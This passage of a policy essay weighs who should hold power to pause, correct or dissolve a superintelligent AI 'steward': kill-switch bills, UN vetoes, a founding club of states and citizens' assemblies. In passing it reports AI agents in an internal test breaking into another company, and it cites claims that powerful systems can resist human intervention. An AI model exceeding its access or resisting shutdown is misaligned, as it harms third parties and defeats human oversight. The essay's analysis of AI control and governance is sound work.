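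The order must be proportionate to the incident. It could require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from running or shut it down. The bill also lists milder measures, including slowing the system, disabling one capability and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors say the bill establishes this graduated framework, but under the text the secretary would only have to consider it when writing the rules. Replacing a model with an earlier version is the closest the bill comes to correction, and nothing in it would let the secretary give a system new goals.

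The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill would not give officials direct access to a developer's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) and notify users as far as practicable. The secretary would then verify compliance and report to Congress.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the higher rate, a company that earned only the qualifying $500 million would lose a year's revenue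 in 25 days, while one that earned tens of billions could defy the order for much longer.

These provisions would improve on the June letter, because a company would know the grounds for an order and have a court to appeal to. But they leave two gaps that would matter a great deal for a steward. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a pause could last until the secretary lifted it or a court intervened. And only the company has an express right to appeal. A foreign government or a hospital that depends on the model would receive notice, if practicable, but neither could challenge the order through the bill's own procedure.

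The bill also may not have covered the two events that its sponsors cite. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill's definition of an incident excludes testing. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company, but the sponsors would do better to write that into the bill. Nothing in the published accounts of the June order clearly matches any of the bill's four kinds of incident. If none applies, the bill would not have authorized the order, and the Commerce Department could still send the same letter again because the bill does not repeal export law.

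As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027. If it didn't pass by then, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Rival bills and objections

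The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch but would leave the companies responsible for deciding to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would ensure that a company could stop its system, but it would not help if the company chose not to.

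A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". If Congress passed it together with Lieu's bill, two departments of the same government could each order a halt, and might disagree about whether one was needed. Choosing "one government" therefore does not fully settle who holds the authority. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also published by Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

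Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to the shutdown power itself. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that officials were unlikely to stop a cyberattack immediately with such a law and far more likely to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to settle for the legal minimum, "a sort of false baseline of safety", instead of competing to be safer than one another.

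Lieu answers that powerful systems can resist human intervention, so the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting them down. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, argues that a reliable way to stop AI would let companies develop it faster, just as brakes let cars go fast.

Neither reply deals with wrongful use, which is Thierer's best point. The June order supports him, since officials used a law written for another purpose and explained very little. But the order also weakens the case for simply rejecting the bill, because it shows that the government will act without a kill-switch law. A statute that specified when it could be used and gave courts a role would at least make misuse easier to identify, but only if it also stopped officials from using the older law instead.

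On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track his bill. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Lieu's bill partly addresses Paul's concern, because its cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most medical software. But a prescription checker that ran on a covered model would still stop working whenever the model did.

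*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University, recommends looking for the least disruptive measure that would end an incident. To do that, an official needs to know the source of the problem and who controls the relevant switch, since that may not be the developer. A government acting alone would probably have to ask the laboratory for this information, so it would be less independent of the company than it looks.

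The president has more basic doubts. WLRN reports that on 14 September Trump dismissed the industry's calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His administration had abruptly shut off two models in June, and two weeks after the remark he signed the accord with the companies. He may have had good reasons each time. But a world that relied on one government would have to live with such changes of mind, and a sole holder that thought the danger was imaginary would probably not act.

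### One government by the four tests

A democratic government has more legitimacy than a laboratory, at least at home. Americans who oppose an order can challenge it in court or vote against the people who gave it, and many would accept the result for that reason. But Americans make up only about 4 percent of humanity, and everyone else would have no more say over the American government's orders than over a company's.

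The government can act quickly if the law is clear and the company cooperates, but it may resist capture less well than a company board. Under Lieu's bill, one secretary, whom the president can dismiss, formally makes the decision, so an outsider might need to persuade only one person. American presidents already have sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, which is a precedent, though not a very reassuring one, for leaving such a decision to one person.

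With present-day AI, this is less dangerous than it sounds because the government can only order a system to stop or do less, and it has to act through a company that can argue, delay and go to court. Giving the government the power of correction would remove the first limit, and having the steward obey the government directly would remove the second. The president could then change the steward's purpose, and the steward would comply before a judge had reviewed the order.

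If the choice were only between the laboratory and one government, the safest arrangement would be to let either order a short pause but let neither correct the steward alone. A holder might still misuse the pause, but it could not alter the steward to serve its own ends. Someone else would still have to decide on correction and dissolution.

This would barely improve fairness, since a country outside the arrangement could still lose the steward's services without warning. Its government would therefore have good reason to want its own system. Kohli argued within two days of the June order that India could no longer do without sovereign AI, meaning AI under its own control. A second steward, answering to a second government, would bring back the rivalry that a single steward was supposed to end. The first government could try to prevent this by force or offer other states a share of authority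 over its existing steward.

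## States acting together: a founding club, a council with vetoes, or a supermajority of all

A government that offered to share its authority over a steward would have to decide how many other states to admit and whether any one state could block an action the rest wanted. A few founding states could divide the votes according to how much each paid in. A council could give its strongest members a veto. Or every state could have one vote, and two-thirds of them could authorize action.

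### A founding club

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes a founding club in detail. He models it on Intelsat, the satellite consortium, and calls it "Intelsat for AGI". The plan is for developing artificial general intelligence and then superintelligence, so applying it to a steward already in office goes beyond its purpose. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

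The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which is also essential, to make China more likely to join later. He concedes that the list is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by a single nation.

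Members would vote in proportion to their equity:

- The United States would have 52 percent.
- The other eight founders would have 15 percent between them.
- Countries that agreed not to train the most advanced models themselves would share 10 percent, half of it equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries would have votes.

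A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as a strength, since the United States is more likely to join if other countries have influence over only a few decisions. Those decisions, which include what goals the AI is aligned with, when to deploy it and any change to the treaty, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes.

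The missing condition matters because, if companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5 percent. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then change the AI's goals by itself. The other members could never change them without the United States, because they would have at most 48 percent between them.

MacAskill adds two safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

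It is unclear whether one founder alone could use a kill switch. Its purpose suggests so, because if all nine leaders had to act together, the United States could disable the safeguard by doing nothing. But if any founder could use it alone, the prime minister of New Zealand could halt a steward that the whole world relied on. A pause that any founder could order, and that expired within a few days, would still guard against a takeover, and a mistaken pause would do less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

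Under this design, correcting a steward would be a major decision, which the United States could always block. The plan doesn't cover dissolution. The other founders' bargaining power is also likely to fade. MacAskill expects them to win concessions by threatening to withhold chips and the machines that make them, but if the steward could build its own chip factories, that threat would no longer work and they would have only their formal rights.

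### A council with vetoes

The best-known council with vetoes is the United Nations Security Council. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) and ten others that serve in rotation. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a non-procedural decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision.

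Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) attributes the rule to two demands. Powerful states insisted on a veto, and small states insisted on a threshold high enough that some of their votes would always be needed. Together, these demands produced "gridlock by default". The note is a rough survey by someone who disclaims expertise, but the Council's record supports its account.

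Suppose a council with the same rule oversees a steward, and the steward hands out rights to mine the seabed by a formula that favours one permanent member's companies. Fourteen members vote to correct the formula. The favoured member votes against, so the steward keeps using it. That member doesn't have to defend the formula or persuade anyone.

On 15 March 2014, Russia vetoed a resolution on the crisis in Ukraine that 13 of the 15 Security Council members supported (Johnson 2014, *Uniting for Peace*). The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in certain decisions, chiefly those on settling disputes peacefully. According to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit*, a commentary on Council procedure, no member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia raised the rule in October, seven months after the vote. A steward's charter would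 need a broader duty to abstain, and a court outside the council to decide when it applied.

A permanent member can also stop the council from finding out what is wrong. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, although 11 members voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee the experts served had no chair and could not work, because Council members had failed for more than nine months to agree on who should lead such committees.

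The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still reports on Iran's nuclear programme, though with some difficulty. Its 35-member board takes most decisions by majority, and no member has a veto. In 2023 OpenAI proposed a similar agency for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and restrict their deployment. A steward's inspectors would be safer under a board like that than under a mandate the UN Security Council has to renew, because any permanent member could veto the renewal. But the IAEA cannot enforce anything itself, and it refers serious cases to the Security Council, where the same vetoes apply.

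A steward that obeys valid orders would face a harder problem if its overseers disagreed about whether an order was in force, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council do over Iran. Britain, France and Germany say they lawfully restored the UN's sanctions in 2025, while Russia and China say the sanctions ended for good on 18 October of that year. A steward in that position would have to choose between its overseers, unless its charter said who decides whether an order is valid.

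### What happens when nobody wins the vote

Whether a veto protects the steward or removes it depends on what happens if the council fails to agree. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the UN Security Council considered two plans for its 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The American draft would have ended the mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political one, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, got three of the nine votes it needed. The mandate expired the next day, which neither draft had proposed.

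If the steward's mandate ran out unless the council renewed it, any permanent member could dissolve the steward with a single vote, and two members could do so by accident while arguing over terms. If the mandate had no end date, any permanent member could keep a failing steward in office by vetoing its dissolution. Accidental or unilateral dissolution seems the worse danger if hospitals and power grids depend on the steward, while a blocked dissolution seems worse if the steward is misbehaving. A charter could reduce both dangers by limiting the steward to its essential duties for a few months after a deadlock while another body decides its future.

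### Going around a veto

The UN has a partial answer to deadlock in the Security Council. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly is to take up the matter immediately. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and the permanent members cannot veto the request.

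The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) stresses that the resolution gave the Assembly no new powers. The Assembly can only make recommendations, and as Johnson points out, states are free to ignore them. Results have therefore varied with the states concerned. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly called on Britain, France and Israel to withdraw from Egypt and created the UN's first peacekeeping force. This helped to end the invasion, though Britain and France were also under heavy American pressure. In 2022 the Assembly demanded that Russia leave Ukraine, but the war was still going on in September 2026.

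A recommendation would have even less effect on a steward that acts only on valid orders. But if the steward's charter counted a two-thirds vote of the Assembly after a veto as a valid order, the Assembly would be far stronger than it is today. It still could not make Russian troops go home, but it could correct the steward without forcing anyone, because the steward would comply. The charter would also have to let the Assembly act on more than threats to peace, so that it could correct problems such as an unfair formula for mining rights.

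Since 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, which gives other states a right to hear the reasons for it. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the Assembly met on 1 October 2026 to discuss the vetoes on Iran, and China explained its vote, but the meeting could not override it.

### How fast states decide

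The Security Council can move quickly. On 27 June 1950, two days after North Korea invaded the South, it recommended that UN members help repel the attack. It could do so because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings over who should represent China. Once the Soviet government saw that the Council was acting without it, its delegates returned and began vetoing resolutions on Korea, and the other members turned to the General Assembly.

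The UN Security Council's deadlock over Syria shows what usually happens when a permanent member objects. Russia and China vetoed resolutions on the crisis on 4 October 2011, 4 February 2012 and 19 July 2012, although all 13 other members supported the second. After nine months, the members still had not agreed. Distance and time zones were not the difficulty, since the United Nations' *Chapter V*, the part of the Charter that sets up the Council, requires it to be able to function continuously.

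Even the two days in 1950 would be too long to wait for a pause, because a steward would work so much faster than people. An emergency session of the Assembly would also be too slow, since the 24 hours are only the time allowed for it to convene. States voting together could handle correction and dissolution, provided someone else could pause the steward first.

### Two-thirds of all states

The General Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 193 members voted, a correction would need 129 votes, and 65 could block it. If sixty stayed away, 89 would be enough, fewer than half of all states. A steward's charter should probably require two-thirds of all members, so that a thinly attended meeting couldn't rewrite the steward's goals.

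Under the supermajority rule, no state has a veto and every state has one vote, whatever its wealth. This helps the island state that the steward's coastal plan would submerge. It has one of the Assembly's 193 votes and can trade it for support, although it would need 64 allies to block a decision.

Giving each country one vote is hard to defend to people in large countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) estimates that about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. That count looks too high, because only countries with at most about 3.5 million people would qualify, and only around sixty UN members are that small. But those sixty, with about one percent of humanity, could almost block a correction by themselves.

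The European Union deals with this by counting both states and people. Most of its laws need the support of at least 55 percent of member states, together containing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A similar rule for the world would stop small states from outvoting most of humanity, but it would also bring China and India, with about 35 percent of the world's people, very close to a joint veto.

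Powerful states have generally refused to let a majority of equal votes bind them. They accepted the UN General Assembly's voting rule only because its resolutions would not be binding. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, rejected weighted votes in 1994, and the United States refused to join. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that his science adviser opposed a global regulatory body the next day, while China, Britain and France called for stronger rules of some kind. For now, a government that objects to a global regulator is very unlikely to let 129 other governments amend a steward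 on its territory.

A deeper objection would remain even if Washington changed its mind. The Assembly's votes belong to governments, and many governments do not answer to the people they govern. If an aligned steward protected people everywhere from massacre by their own rulers, two-thirds of the world's governments might well vote to correct it to keep it out of their internal affairs. That vote would be valid even though the people it exposed to massacre had no say in it.

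### The case for a club of democracies

*AGI and World Government* argues for leaving such governments out. It also argues for including several governments rather than one, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can oppose it. MacAskill's proposal adds that countries afraid of losing power to one another will probably insist on checks. *AGI and World Government* favors a coalition of democracies over a body of all states, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power.

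The note also cites a survey in 24 countries, where 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the military. In the countries most likely to join an AI project, only 31 percent did. The gap is large, but respondents were answering about their own country, not the world, and nearly a third of those in the likely member countries still approved. The survey is better evidence of what voters might tolerate than of how their governments would use a key.

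Another argument rests on the number of people represented. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people raises that number by eight orders of magnitude. Moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. The note concludes that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. But by the same measure, replacing one dictator with a junta of ten would be worth as much as giving seven billion excluded people a say. The measure may reflect the variety of moral views in a group fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what the group owes the people it excludes.

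The democratic argument also supports a much larger club than MacAskill's. His nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population and do not include France, India or Brazil. He chose them because they share secrets or help to make chips. If accountability to voters is the qualification, India has a stronger claim to membership than its absence suggests. Such a club would also need a way to suspend a founder that stopped being democratic, but the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could block its own suspension.

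Excluded states have a strong objection, because their people would live under the steward just as the founders' people would. The all-affected and all-subjected principles give these people a claim to a say whether or not their rulers are elected. If a farmer lives under a military government, the club would deny her a say because her own government already does. Developing countries made the same complaint in the 1960s and 1970s about international bodies that gave rich states more votes, and they still say that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund underrepresent them.

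Exclusion is also dangerous. The note warns that outsiders who expect a world government might steal the model's weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. It recommends offering outsiders benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. If only the founders can change the steward's goals, however, outsiders have nothing but the founders' promise not to turn it against them later.

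One way to reduce these risks is to separate the powers. The founders could keep the pause, which they can use quickly and which expires, while correction would require the agreement of both the founders and two-thirds of all states. Neither the club nor a majority of autocrats could then change the steward's purpose alone. But a steward that needs correction would be more likely to go uncorrected, and the farmer would still have no say, because only governments would vote.

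## A global assembly of citizens, elected or chosen by lot

The farmer could have a say through a body that represents people instead of governments. The world's voters could elect a parliament, or organisers could choose an assembly's members from the population by lottery, a method called sortition. Either body's votes on the steward could be advisory, leaving the keyholders free to ignore them, or binding, so that the steward would treat them as valid orders.

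### An elected world parliament

The closest existing model is the European Parliament, which EU voters have elected directly since 1979. It can dismiss the European Commission, the EU's executive, by a two-thirds vote. In 1999 the whole Commission resigned after a damning report on fraud and mismanagement, before the Parliament could vote it out. An assembly elected across many countries can therefore hold something like a power of dissolution, and may not have to use it.

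A world parliament would do well on legitimacy because it would meet Abizadeh's condition that people without keys can choose and replace the keyholders. A parliament that sat all year could also take up an urgent question within days.

Many of the elections to a global assembly would not be free. If a parliament of 1,000 had seats in proportion to population, each member would represent 8.2 million people and China would have about 170 seats. China's government does not let opposition parties compete for power, so it would in effect appoint those members. Other authoritarian governments would do the same, and the members they appointed would probably vote much as their ambassadors do at the United Nations.

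Fair elections have a weakness too. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argued in *Against Elections* (2014) that voters know too little about most issues to tell whether their representatives serve them well, so powerful interests can capture those representatives without voters removing them at the next election. The problem would be worse with a steward, because voters would have to judge whether their member had been right about a change to a superintelligence's goals. Guerrero would replace the general-purpose legislature with many single-issue ones, each with 300 people chosen by lottery for three-year terms. These members wouldn't campaign for office, so nobody could buy influence over them by funding their campaigns.

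### How the lottery works

No list of everyone alive exists to draw names from, and many people decline an invitation. Organisers therefore use stratified selection, which sets quotas so that the final group resembles the population in certain respects. If 400 women and 200 men volunteer for 100 places, and the quotas require 50 of each, each woman has a one in eight chance of selection and each man one in four. The quotas correct for men's reluctance to volunteer, but not for differences the organisers did not think to measure.

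The first worldwide citizens' assembly, held online in 2021, discussed climate change. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, describe how its organisers chose 100 members:

1. Software picked 100 points on the world map at random. More populous areas had a higher chance, up to a cap.
2. The organisers found a local group near each point to act as "community host". The hosts recruited 675 candidates between them, each within 200 kilometres of a point.
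3. A second lottery picked one candidate for each point, so that the hundred matched the world's population in age, gender, education and opinion on climate change.

The assembly's members closely matched the targets. Half were women, and 60 percent thought climate change was a global crisis, compared with a target of 59 percent.

The second step was much less random than the others. Hosts were supposed to recruit people at least two degrees of separation from them, but some turned to friends and colleagues because of the pandemic, street crime or lack of time. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event.

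This probably did little harm in an assembly without power. If the assembly could dissolve a steward, a government that controlled the hosts in its country could make sure every candidate was loyal, and the second lottery would only choose among them. In 2021, 18 of the 100 points were in China.

### What the odds guarantee

A minority is unlikely to win a majority of seats in a random draw. For a faction that makes up 40 percent of humanity, the chance of getting at least 51 of 100 seats is the sum of C(100, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(100 − *k*) for every *k* from 51 to 100, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from 100. This comes to about 2 percent. In an assembly of 1,000, the faction's chance of a majority is less than one in ten billion.

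If an act needs two-thirds of the votes, a small assembly chosen by lot is less reliable than a large one. A faction with 30 percent of the population should be too small to block the act. But in an assembly of 100, the faction has about a 22 percent chance of getting the 34 seats it needs to do so, and luck could therefore keep a failing steward in office. With 1,000 members, the chance of a blocking minority falls to about 1 percent.

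Even a large assembly leaves out most small countries. If organisers draw 1,000 people from 8.2 billion, a country of one million people has about an 11 percent chance of getting a member (1 − (1 − 1/8,200)^1,000). The 10,000 islanders whose home the steward would flood have a chance of about one in 820. In 2021 the lottery points fell in only 49 countries and territories, and none fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are all badly exposed to climate change.

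The organisers of a second global assembly, in 2026, slightly favoured regions threatened by climate change, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). A steward's charter could go further and reserve a seat for any people whose survival was at stake. The islanders could then explain their case to the other 999 members, but would still have only one vote.

### Trials and their influence

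The 100 members of the 2021 assembly met for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and 98 stayed to the end, according to Global Assembly, the organisers' network. They wrote a declaration, which the organisers presented at COP26, that year's UN climate summit. The UN secretary-general endorsed the project, but Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced climate policy. No government had asked for the advice or promised to respond to it. The members were also given a very broad question, how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively, so their answers gave negotiators little they could adopt.

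The 2026 assembly had a narrower question, on food and climate, and was better connected to governments. Brazil, which had presided over the COP30 summit, supported it as part of a new "Citizens' Track". The organisers' *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (Iswe Foundation, 2025) promised citizens a "direct, formal role" in climate policy.

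Over 42 hours, 105 people from about 60 countries agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85 percent support. In Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, concedes that governments must now decide whether to listen. COP31 ended in November without an overarching agreement (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026), so the recommendations had no central agreement to shape.

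Meta, which owns Facebook, has run larger exercises on AI with Stanford University. They use deliberative polling, in which people are surveyed before and after discussing a subject in small groups. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what principles should guide AI chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024). In another forum a year later, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents.

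Meta says the findings inform its product and policy decisions. This commits it to very little, since a company can consider advice and then do what it had planned. A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to use this kind of input. The forums show that a company can consult people in several countries about AI, but they are not evidence that the public changed what Meta did.

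Two citizens' assemblies that discussed AI in 2025 and 2026 could only make recommendations. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals, published in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre, a research body at a university in Lausanne, wanted the proposals to inform public debate and had no authority to enact them. A year later, about 150 EU citizens finished a three-month panel on democracy that also covered AI. The European Commission says their 23 recommendations will "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. It is too early to tell whether the recommendations will change that work.

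A global citizens' assembly on AI is still a proposal. In July 2026, researchers and campaigners published a white paper urging the UN to create a citizens' track for AI like the one for climate, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

Some national assemblies have had influence. France's climate assembly made 149 proposals, and several are now law. Ireland's assemblies helped end the deadlock over same-sex marriage and abortion. In both countries the national government had set up the assembly, and either parliament or the voters could act on its advice. There was no comparable authority for the global assemblies to advise.

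This would not be a problem for an assembly whose vote bound the steward, because the steward would carry out the decision. But the trials are a rather poor guide to how such an assembly would behave, because governments could ignore the members in 2021, so nobody had much reason to bribe or threaten them.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an assembly with more power. A hundred randomly selected Americans, serving for two years, would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values that AI models should follow. To get federal contracts, laboratories would have to train their models on one of the three. They could still refuse and lose the contracts, an option a steward would not have.

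### Obeying people nobody chose

Political theorists disagree about whether such a vote should bind everyone else. Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections favour people who are ambitious, well connected and good at speaking, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power. She would let an assembly of 150 to 1,000 people chosen by lot set the agenda and make laws. In earlier work she argued that a group of people who think differently can often solve problems better than a group of similar experts.

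The 2021 assembly supports her first argument better than her second. It included people who would rarely win an election, such as farmers and fishers. But Curato and colleagues found that diverse backgrounds did not produce equally diverse arguments. At recruitment, 32 percent of the members said climate change was not a global crisis, yet nobody argued this in the discussions. Radical criticism of capitalism, which is common among climate activists, was also largely missing.

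Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a binding assembly requires everyone else to defer blindly to its members. A voter has some reason to trust a representative whose views she knows and whom she can vote out, but those reasons do not apply to a stranger chosen by lot. She also cannot assume that the stranger will decide as she would, because members change their minds as they learn things the public does not.

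In the 2026 assembly, support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions. If support for dissolving a steward rose by as much, from 30 to 59 percent, an assembly that decided by simple majority would pass the motion, while about 70 percent of humanity might still oppose it.

Defenders of sortition reply that members are supposed to change their minds, and that other people probably would have too if they had heard the same evidence. They also point out that voters have to obey representatives they voted against. Both points are fair, but people outside the assembly still have no control over it. Nobody can vote its members out, and with 1,000 seats, each person's chance of selection is about one in eight million.

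Lafont's objection is therefore strong against letting an assembly dissolve the steward by itself, but weaker if someone else must confirm the decision. In Ireland, the assemblies only made recommendations, and the whole electorate decided on same-sex marriage and abortion in referendums. Lafont supports assemblies that challenge existing laws or warn the public about issues it has neglected. A worldwide referendum would be hard to hold and would face the same problem with unfree countries as a world parliament, but other holders of authority could confirm the assembly's decision instead.

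The objection is weaker still if the assembly has only a right to block. Suppose a club of governments wants to change the steward's goals and needs the assembly's consent. People outside the assembly would have to defer to it if it refused, but without it they would have to defer to the governments, most of which they did not elect either. John Dryzek, a theorist of deliberative democracy, makes a similar comparison in his foreword to the evaluation of the 2021 assembly, judging the limited ways citizens can now take part in global governance to be worse. However, a mistaken assembly could use its right to block to keep a bad steward from being corrected.

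### Capturing the people around the assembly

An outsider would have to win over 51 members to control an assembly of 100, or 501 to control an assembly of 1,000. Bribing 501 members at a million dollars each would cost about $500 million, which is very little for control of civilization. The organisers paid each member $600 in 2021. For members who earned less than ten dollars a day, a bribe of far less than a million dollars could be hard to refuse.

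Keeping the members' names secret until after the vote would help, as it does when courts hide jurors' identities in dangerous trials, but it would be difficult. In 2021 each member worked with a local host, and 64 percent needed a translator, so many people knew who they were. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to check that the draw was fair. Organisers could publish the software in advance, let independent auditors watch the draw, and release the names afterwards. A secret ballot would add some protection, because a briber could not check how a member had voted.

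It may be easier to capture the people who inform the members than the members themselves. In 2021 a committee of nine experts advised on the question, the briefing booklet and the choice of speakers. The committee decided to concentrate on what the world could do in the next five years. The committee and the members neglected mostly the same arguments, such as the case for giving up economic growth. Curato and colleagues can only conjecture that the committee's neglect caused the members' neglect. If it did, an outsider could influence the 100 members by persuading five of the nine experts.

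Neither the steward nor its builders should be the only source of advice on its removal, however much they know about it. Frazier's plan has this weakness, because experts from government and industry would write the training materials, and laboratories could submit constitutions for the assembly to choose from. A safer process would let supporters and opponents of a correction each prepare a briefing, and let members call their own witnesses. Members of the 2021 assembly had only one chance to question experts in a plenary session.

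Facilitators and translators also have influence. Many members treated the facilitators as teachers, and some facilitators offered their own values along with the facts. One member in South Asia, who understood both languages, heard a translator give different opinions from the woman he was translating. A recording and a second translator would expose this. An AI could translate more cheaply, but if a single system translated for everyone, whoever controlled it could distort the whole debate.

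### Acts slow enough for an assembly

The 2021 assembly ended about five months after the draw for locations, and the 2026 assembly about six. An EU assembly on bees and other pollinating insects took nine months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU youth demand urgent action on pollinators as ecosystems face risks*. A steward running at three hundred times human speed would have the equivalent of about sixty years during the 2021 sessions alone, so an assembly that has to convene first could not order an urgent pause in time.

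Organisers could save time by selecting the members in advance. Frazier's council would train for three months before its term and then be available for two years. A standing assembly like this could probably meet within days. But some members of the 2021 assembly had to travel at night to find electricity and an internet connection, and one lived under a curfew in a conflict zone. If the assembly voted on an emergency at a few hours' notice, it would hear least from members like these.

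Such an assembly is much better suited to correcting or dissolving the steward, because those decisions can wait once the steward is paused. For a correction, 1,000 people without technical training could hardly write a safe amendment to the steward's goals, but they could choose between finished drafts, as in Frazier's plan, and judge whether they wanted to live with the results. For dissolution, they would first need a credible plan for running the hospitals and power grids. They could then decide whether people would be better off without the steward.

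If the pause expired after two weeks and the assembly needed three months to vote, the steward would resume work long before then. The charter would have to allow a longer pause for cases that go to the assembly, or limit the steward to its essential duties until the members decide, as it could after a deadlock in a council.

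## How to allocate votes

In an assembly of individuals, each member can have one vote. Allocating votes is harder in a council of states, because its members could range from Tuvalu, with about 9,400 people, to India, with nearly 1.5 billion. A state's share of the votes is also a poor guide to its voting power, which is how often its choice can change the result.

Suppose three states hold 50, 49 and 1 of the votes on correcting a steward, and a correction needs 51. The largest state can pass a correction if either of the others joins it. The two smaller states have only 50 votes between them, so they can't pass one without it. The middle state has 49 times as many votes as the smallest but the same power, since either can give the largest state the votes it needs.

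### Two measures of voting power

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, starts from a list of every group of members with enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without that member's votes. Each member's index is the number of groups to which that member is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

In the example, the largest state can win with the middle state, with the smallest, or with both, and it is critical to all three groups. Each of the other states is critical only when it is the largest state's sole partner, because when all three vote together, either of them could leave without changing the result. The largest state is critical three times and the others once each, so the indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

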